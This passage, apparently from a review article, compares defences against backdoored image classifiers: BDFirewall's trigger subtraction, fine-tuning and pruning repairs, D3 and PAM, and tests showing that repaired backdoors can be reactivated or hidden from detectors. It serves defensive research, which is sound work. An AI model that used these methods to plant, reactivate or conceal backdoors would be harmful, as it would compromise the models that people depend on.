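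The defense did worse against SIG when the wave was stronger. With six waves across the image and a strength of 20, SIG ended with an ASR of 2.76% and a PA of 77.41%. With three waves and a strength of 40, it ended with an ASR of 7.67% and a PA of 59.12%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to strength, but frequency changed too, so the comparison can't separate their effects. They also report that new trigger patterns lowered ASR by 0.44 points on average, a figure that matches the average of the other five patterns they tried, without the strong wave. With the strong wave included, ASR rose by about 0.6 points on average and PA fell by about 2.2.

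Subtraction still worked on the larger photographs in Imagenette. The complete defence left Blended with an ASR of 7.93% and a PA of 67.31%, and LF with an ASR of 1.24% and a PA of 81.03%. ZIP and SampDetox both left LF with an ASR above 90% in the same tests. On CIFAR-100, PA was 49.28% for Blended and only 38.59% for SIG, with a CA of around 60% for both models.

### Familiar pictures and familiar patterns

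In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the subtraction network was trained on CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues repeated the tests with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The ASR of SIG rose from 1.95% to 8.41%, LF from 4.41% to 7.82% and Blended from 4.01% to 5.23%. CA fell by an average of 5.31 points over all eleven attacks. The network has to learn what ordinary picture content looks like in order to treat it as noise, so it is unsurprising that the defence weakened most against the overlays.

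This was a fairly easy test because the two datasets, despite having different classes, both consist of 32 × 32 photographs from the same large collection. The datasets would differ much more for a user who has X-rays or satellite images but only everyday photographs for training.

The made-up patterns raise a similar worry, because Blended closely resembles the training data. It uses the same mixing formula, its ratio of 0.2 lies well inside the training range, and its cartoon cat is rather like a set of coloured shapes on a plain background. The low ASR for Blended is therefore only modest evidence that the network can handle overlays in general. SIG and LF are better evidence, because SIG adds a wave instead of blending in a picture, LF uses an optimised pattern, and the network still removed enough of both.

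An overlay that looks like the pictures themselves would be harder to estimate. If the attacker blended in an ordinary photograph of a horse, the network might treat both the horse and the picture underneath as normal content and output almost nothing. Blend ratios below 0.1 or above 0.4 would also fall outside its training range. On harmless images, the network might wrongly subtract a watermark or a real reflection in a shop window.

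Li and colleagues report no test of BDFirewall against an attacker who designs a trigger with the defence in mind. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found almost no tests of this kind. When they re-evaluated selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse. BDFirewall's evaluation is still broader than many in their review, which mostly rely on simple visible patches.

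### Speed, and the price of fewer steps

For a single image, BDFirewall took 0.12 seconds, SampDetox 0.40 and ZIP 7.49. For a batch of 128 images, BDFirewall took 0.81 seconds, ZIP 80.50 and SampDetox 238.48. Li and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to 111 times over the faster of the other two methods, but the batch times give a speed-up of about 99 times.

SampDetox's batch time also looks odd. At 0.40 seconds per image, it could clean 128 images one after another in about 51 seconds, less than a quarter of its time for the batch. BDFirewall is clearly faster, but the larger ratios reflect how the other methods handle batches as much as the methods themselves.

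BDFirewall spends nearly all its time on the global pass, because patch removal and subtraction need only one run of each network. In the test that varied the number of denoising steps, cleaning took 0.65 seconds with all 20 steps and 0.02 seconds with none. But using fewer steps makes the defence much less effective. With five steps of DDIM, the faster sampling method, SIG's ASR rose from 1.95% to 6.42% and its PA fell from 74.71% to 55.08%. With a single step, ASR was 18.21% and PA was 28.67%.

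SIG's ASR was 14.94% after patch removal and subtraction without noise, but it reached 53.26% with noise and no denoising. The noise left in the image therefore helped this attack, possibly because the SIG model tends to give the target label to badly degraded images, regardless of how much of the wave remains. The BadNets and WaNet models did not show this tendency, as both had an ASR below 0.2% under the same treatment.

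### Triggers that are part of the scene

Patch removal and subtraction both depend on a difference between the trigger and the picture. Li and colleagues expected them to fail when the trigger looks natural, and tested three attacks. The defence unexpectedly worked against PhysicalBA and ReFool. They concluded that these two attacks still add something foreign to the image.

The successes against PhysicalBA and ReFool provide little evidence about subtraction. Yu and colleagues describe PhysicalBA as a patch attack that uses physical transformations to make the trigger more robust, so it is a natural target for the patch stage. ReFool's reflections are true overlays, but SampDetox also stopped that attack in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test without subtracting anything.

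BDFirewall failed against the third attack, a semantic backdoor in which the attacker trains the model to give a chosen label to every green car. The attack doesn't require altering the image, so there is no added pattern to estimate, and a perfect subtraction network would correctly output nothing. Because the green car is itself the trigger, any cleaning that preserves the car and its colour also leaves the trigger in place.

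Li and colleagues consider the practical impact limited because the attacker can't add this kind of trigger to an arbitrary image. This does limit an attacker who wants to cause errors on any image, but the owner of a green car may still set off the backdoor with an unaltered photograph.

### Later defences and the lack of outside tests

BDFirewall appeared as a preprint in August 2025 without code, although Abad and colleagues found that about 80% of the defence papers they reviewed came with code. Several teams have rerun SampDetox and ZIP, but the evidence for subtraction so far seems to come entirely from Li and colleagues' own experiments.

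The 2026 defence papers do not compare their methods with BDFirewall. Miah and Bi leave it out of their comparison, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy name ZIP and SampDetox among existing restoration methods but don't mention it. Yu and colleagues discuss BDFirewall but exclude methods that need clean data from their tests, and they say it needs clean images to calibrate its detection thresholds. Li and colleagues describe no such calibration, but their networks need clean images for training, so the objection still holds, though for a different reason.

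SemPurify, Yu and colleagues' own method, rebuilds the image instead of subtracting an estimated trigger. An image-tagging model first produces tags for the image's contents, such as "church" and "sky", and a detailed numerical description of the image. SemPurify then blurs the image, and a text-to-image diffusion model restores it using the blurred copy, the tags and the description as guides.

On CIFAR-10, SemPurify left an ASR of 1.17% and a PA of 82.84% for a random-noise overlay at a blend ratio of 0.2, and an ASR of 2.37% and a PA of 83.16% for a Hello Kitty overlay at 0.1. Both PAs are well above BDFirewall's 74.69% for Blended, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and Yu and colleagues' Hello Kitty overlay was half as strong as Li and colleagues'. Yu and colleagues did not test SIG or LF.

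Part of an overlay may also get through SemPurify's guides. On Imagenette, with a cartoon elephant as the overlay, ASR was 0.31% and PA 60.22% when only the tags guided the restoration. ASR was 6.96% and PA 72.58% with only the numerical description, and 6.11% and 77.65% with both guides. The description comes from the triggered image, so it could carry traces of the elephant along with the detail that makes the restored picture recognisable.

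Lite-BD's results can also be loosely compared with BDFirewall's. In Miah and Bi's CIFAR-10 tests, Lite-BD's PA for SIG was 42.8% or 51.6%, depending on the super-resolution network, far below BDFirewall's 74.71%. For LF it was 89.3% with either network, about 10 points above BDFirewall. Subtraction may therefore be most useful against strong, regular overlays such as SIG's wave, but confirming this would require testing both defences on the same backdoored models.

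## Probes of the model: the backdoor that cleaning leaves in place

Input purification never changes the model, so whatever remains of a trigger reaches a fully working backdoor. A defender who has the model's parameters can instead try to repair the model so that even an intact trigger has no effect. Repair doesn't fail on the same triggers as purification. In one set of tests, simple retraining removed the backdoor for SIG's wave, which cleaning the whole image hardly affects, but left the Blended backdoor almost intact. A repaired model can also keep much of its backdoor in a form that the original trigger no longer activates.

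### Residue in the image and residue in the weights

The ASR after a global pass depends on both how much of the trigger remains in the image and how sensitive the model is to it. Researchers could measure the sensitivity separately by giving the backdoored model uncleaned images with the trigger at many strengths and noting where it starts to respond. Suppose a model responds to a Blended pattern at any ratio above 0.08. A pass that weakens the pattern from 0.2 to 0.12 would fail on this model but succeed on one that responds only at 0.15 or higher.

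Tests of repaired models normally use the full trigger, so a low ASR must result from a change in the model. The backdoor may be gone, or this particular trigger may just no longer activate it. Distinguishing these cases requires other probes, which compare the model's internal activations or check how easily the backdoor comes back.

### Fine-tuning and pruning, trigger by trigger

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, compared ways to repair backdoored PreActResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, and the defender had 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training set.

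Fine-tuning continues the model's training on these clean images. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each label, looks for one that is exceptionally small, and trains the model to ignore it. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

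| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | SIG | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.03% | 89.73% | 98.27% | 99.92% | 99.28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.48% | 17.10% | 2.37% | 96.11% | 78.44% |
| ANP | 4.88% | 2.22% | 36.42% | 84.88% | 39.99% |
| Fine-pruning | 57.13% | 1.09% | 26.20% | 99.26% | 98.97% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.27% | 7.53% | 98.27% | 99.92% | 1.41% |

Neural Cleanse did not change the accuracy or ASR of the SIG and Blended models, so it probably found no trigger to remove. That would make sense because it searches for small triggers, and both of these patterns cover the whole image.

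These results can be compared with those of the global pass, because Li and colleagues seem to have used some of the same models. Their Blended model had the same CA and ASR before cleaning, to two decimal places, and their BadNets model had the same ASR. Wei and colleagues downloaded their models from BackdoorBench's website where they could. Fine-tuning stopped BadNets, while Li and colleagues' global pass had no effect on it. Against Blended, fine-tuning did less than the pass. The SIG model is closer to the one Yang and colleagues tested, where SIG survived the pass.

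How hard a trigger is to remove therefore depends on whether the defender cleans the image or the model. Noise has to hide the pattern in the image, which is hard when the pattern is a strong, regular wave. Fine-tuning has to break the model's association between the pattern and the target label, and the pattern's strength may have little effect on how hard that is.

### Why the SIG backdoor was easy to remove

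How SIG poisons its training data probably explains much of its low ASR after fine-tuning. SIG is a clean-label attack, so it adds the wave only to images of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so poisoning 10% of them means poisoning every image in the target class. With no training examples of that class without the wave, the model may hardly learn to recognise the class itself. The SIG model's CA was 84.48%, about 9 points below the Blended model's. That gap is nearly as large as the drop that would come from misclassifying every test image of the target class.

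About 250 of the clean images used for fine-tuning are from the target class. The model presumably gets most of them wrong at first, so fine-tuning changes it considerably, and CA rose to 90.80%. The Blended model already classifies clean images well, so fine-tuning has little to correct.

The other clean-label attack, LC, shows the same drop in accuracy. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports a CA of 94.86% for LC models at 5% poisoning and 85.80% at 10%.

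Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found SIG much harder to repair in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their SIG model had a CA of 88.81%, close to their other models, so it evidently recognised the target class without the wave. Its ASR was 99.57% after Neural Cleanse and 93.62% after I-BAU, which trains the model to resist reconstructed triggers. The ASR was 35.22% after SAU, a related method, and 11.95% after ANP. They attribute the difficulty to clean-label training, which entangles the trigger's features with those of the target class. They didn't report results for plain fine-tuning, but its success in Wei and colleagues' test may well depend on the extreme poisoning there.

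Pruning results also vary between teams. Against Blended, ANP left an ASR of 84.88% in Wei and colleagues' test, 4.30% in Zhu, Wei and colleagues' test, and 0.07% in Min and colleagues' test at 10% poisoning. Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the best result, judged partly by ASR. A real defender has no triggered images, so they can't measure ASR to choose a threshold. Min and colleagues also used a noise pattern rather than a picture as the Blended trigger.

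### Moving the weights further away

Wei and colleagues describe an ideal repair as one that minimises

L_clean − L_backdoor

where L_clean is the model's loss on clean images and L_backdoor is its loss when the target label is taken as the right answer for triggered images. A high L_backdoor means that the trigger no longer works. Fine-tuning lowers only the first term, because the defender has no triggered images.

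To see what this does to the backdoor, they drew a straight line through the weights before and after fine-tuning, w₀ and w₁:

w(s) = w₀ + s · (w₁ − w₀)

The model at s = 0 is the backdoored one, and the model at s = 1 is the fine-tuned one. The tests covered points up to s = 2 for BadNets, WaNet, the input-aware attack and ISSBA. L_backdoor stayed low up to s = 1 for all except BadNets. Beyond s = 1 it rose sharply and ASR fell, while the clean loss changed little. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction, but not far enough.

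They explain this with a second-order approximation. If w₀ is a minimum of L_backdoor, then

L_backdoor(w(s)) − L_backdoor(w₀) ≈ (s²/2) · dᵀHd

where d = w₁ − w₀ and H describes how steeply L_backdoor curves around w₀. The loss should therefore grow with the square of the distance. But dᵀHd can be zero or close to it in some directions, and moving the weights that way would leave the backdoor working. Distance helps only if the direction affects the backdoor.

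Their own method, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), fine-tunes the model while pushing some of its weights away from where they started. It minimises

−‖v − v₀‖ + λ · max(0, L_clean − ε)

where v is the weights of the linear layer that turns features into a label, and v₀ is their starting value. The second term applies only when the clean loss exceeds ε, which is 0.1 by default, and λ, set to 10, controls how heavily it counts. D3 also restricts the overall size of v, because the model could otherwise gain distance just by doubling every weight, which would hardly change its labels.

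D3 reduced the attack success rate to 0.22% for Blended and 1.31% for LF, with clean accuracy above 92% for both. It reduced the attack success rate to 0.74% for BadNets and 0.04% for WaNet. SAU also works on overlays. It left attack success rates of 1.57% for Blended and 0.71% for LF, though its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower than D3's.

Raising λ to 40 increased Blended's ASR to 23.36%, while CA rose by only half a point. A defender who can measure only CA would see a slight improvement and miss that the repair had become worse.

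Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model so that small changes to its weights make little difference. In the hardest version, fine-tuning left Blended at 82.17%, while D3 left it at 2.74%.

All of these repairs rely on clean images, except where Neural Cleanse did nothing, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) finds that repair in general still depends heavily on having adequate clean data. The images need not be real photographs, at least on CIFAR-10, where D3 left Blended at 0.20% using 2,500 images generated by a diffusion model.

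### When the backdoor comes back

Min and colleagues asked whether a low ASR means a repair has removed the backdoor. They briefly trained repaired models on a small set of mostly clean images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label, and measured ASR again. If a repaired model regains its backdoor much faster than a clean model learns one, some of the original backdoor must remain.

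Min and colleagues used two models for comparison. One had never had a backdoor, and the other was a backdoored model fine-tuned on images with the real trigger and their correct labels. They call the second approach exact purification, and it requires knowledge of the trigger that a defender doesn't have. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning. FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF are further repair methods, and PAM is Min and colleagues' own.

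| Model | Blended: before | Blended: after retraining | BadNets: before | BadNets: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.90% | 8.12% | 0.57% | 0.20% |
| Exact purification | 3.37% | 4.93% | 0.94% | 1.08% |
| ANP | 0.30% | 54.93% | 4.24% | 100% |
| I-BAU | 5.77% | 100% | 1.61% | 100% |
| FT-SAM | 2.01% | 78.93% | 2.14% | 100% |
| FST | 0.81% | 99.87% | 0.78% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.00% | 99.80% | 1.08% | 100% |
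| PAM | 1.67% | 2.69% | 1.14% | 3.90% |

The contrast with the clean model is strong evidence that most of these repairs left part of the backdoor in place. One exception was ANP against Blended with 1% poisoning, where the ASR was still only 0.82% after retraining. The tests provide little evidence about smooth overlays, because the Blended pattern was random noise and Min and colleagues didn't include SIG or LF.

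An attacker can rarely retrain a model that someone else has repaired. Min and colleagues therefore also tested an attack that keeps the weights unchanged and adds small, calculated changes to the triggered images. This raised ASR by 66 points on average. The same changes had little effect on clean images or on models without a backdoor.

Their explanation resembles Wei and colleagues'. They mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model in varying proportions. For most repairs, ASR exceeded 20% once the backdoored model made up a little more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, ASR was still at or below 2% at that point, and the backdoor returned only when the backdoored model's share exceeded about 80%. The usual repairs thus stop soon after the trigger fails, at weights from which a little training restores the backdoor.

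PAM, short for Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move the model further along this path. At each training step it temporarily shifts the current weights W towards the backdoored weights W₀:

W + ρ · (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

ρ sets the length of the shift. At the shifted point, PAM calculates how the weights should change to give the correct labels, then applies that change to W itself. The backdoor is more active at the shifted point, so training continues to counter it after the trigger has stopped working at W. PAM uses reconstructions from BTI-DBF as its triggered images.

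PAM kept the backdoor from returning in nearly all of these tests, although on ResNet-50 the ASR for ISSBA rose from 1.62% to 14.23%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. They suggest choosing the largest ρ that keeps CA acceptable, and report that results change little once ρ exceeds 0.3.

### Activations inside a repaired model

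Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the remaining backdoor in the network's activations. They first find the neurons in each layer that respond most to the trigger. They then compare the activations of these neurons on triggered images in different models. If S_r is the similarity between the repaired model and the backdoored one, and S_c the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one, the score for a layer is

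(S_r − S_c) / (1 − S_c)

The backdoor existence coefficient is the average of the layer scores. It is 1 for the original backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. A layer with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, would score about 0.71.

The coefficient stayed high after many repairs that brought ASR close to zero. It was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and especially high for FST, which resets the model's final layer. The earlier layers of the FST models evidently still responded to the trigger, but the new final layer did not turn that response into the target label.

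D3 could have a similar weakness, since it measures distance only in the linear layer. But in a plot by Wei and colleagues, triggered BadNets images return to the clusters of their true classes after D3, which suggests that the features changed too. A plot for Blended would be more useful, because plain fine-tuning already removes BadNets.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also reactivated backdoors by making small, calculated changes to the trigger, and success usually increased with the coefficient. Similar changes can also fool clean models, which weakens the evidence that the backdoor survived. When they could use the model's parameters to calculate the changes, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 93.92% for repaired models and 85.00% for clean ones. When they could only query the model, the rates were 59.93% and 56.98%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gap when they used the parameters was much wider, at 71.04% for repaired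 models and 39.76% for clean ones.

The coefficient is also useful to researchers rather than defenders, because computing it requires triggered images, the original backdoored model and a clean model for comparison.

### Follow-up tests in 2026

Zhu, Wei and colleagues repeated the retraining test with SIG and ReFool's reflections, two overlays that Min and colleagues had left out. Retraining raised the ASR against PAM from 4.04% to 69.62% for SIG and from 6.70% to 82.50% for ReFool.

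The paper's method, BI-BAU, creates altered images that push the model's features towards the backdoor while keeping the picture recognisable, and trains the model to label them correctly. With the better version of BI-BAU, retraining brought the attack success rate back up to only 33.77% for SIG, 11.60% for ReFool and 4.30% for Blended. The repair lowered the SIG model's clean accuracy from 88.81% to 82.29%.

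They also included an idealised repair that uses the real trigger. After retraining, the ASR stayed at 0.00% for SIG but rose to 70.80% for ReFool. A high ASR after retraining may therefore mean that the model quickly relearned the trigger, not that the repair missed part of it. Individual figures also call for caution, because for Blended on the same kind of classifier, one of their tables gives BTI-DBF an ASR of 5.60% after repair and another gives 82.60%.

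The problem extends beyond small image classifiers. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that pruned vision-language models quickly regained their backdoors, and that the backdoors returned more slowly after the paper's own repair. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor from patterns that occur naturally in clean images. Its attack success rate stayed above 96% when a new model was trained on the backdoored model's outputs for clean data.

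A partial repair can make a backdoor harder to find. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) found in *Backdoor in the Loop* that a weak clean-up made compromised text-search models look more normal to detectors while the original backdoor kept working. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020) described an earlier, related attack in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*. They retrained a backdoored model to ignore simple trigger features so that it would rely on subtler ones.

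### Cleaning the images of a repaired model

A defender who has the model's parameters could repair the model and clean its inputs. There is some reason to expect the two to complement each other. In Wei and colleagues' test, fine-tuning left WaNet at 17.10%, but a global cleaning pass handles it well. Fine-tuning dealt with BadNets and SIG, which the pass can leave almost intact. A partly repaired model may also need a stronger or more exact trigger, so residue that would have activated the original backdoor might no longer be enough.

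In the closest test, Zhu, Liang and Wu added random noise to the inputs of repaired models, apparently using the Blended attack. The attacker had already queried the repaired model and adjusted the trigger to it. For the model repaired with FT-SAM, ASR was 87.29% without noise and 88.04% with noise of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 grey levels. With noise of 0.05, ASR was still 74.57%, and CA had fallen to 70.12%. For the model repaired with SAU, ASR was 84.11% with the lighter noise and 56.74% with the heavier noise, which reduced CA to 67.95%.

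This suggests that light noise may be a poor safeguard against reactivation, but it isn't a test of a global pass, because nothing removed the noise afterwards. It is also weak evidence about an attacker who keeps using the original trigger.

Against that simpler attacker, cleaning may do more harm than good once a repair has worked. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images carry the Blended trigger. Judging by the ASR after D3, fewer than one of them would get the target label. A global pass that lowers CA by 4 points would add about 40 errors among the clean images. The calculation changes if the repair has failed, but the defender usually can't tell, because CA is similar either way.

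Fine-tuning the model on clean images that have already gone through the global pass might reduce the accuracy lost to that pass, since the model would learn to classify slightly smoothed pictures. Researchers could test this by running the same backdoored models with the repair alone, the pass alone and both together. The tests could cover SIG, Blended and LF, including SIG models trained at low poisoning rates.
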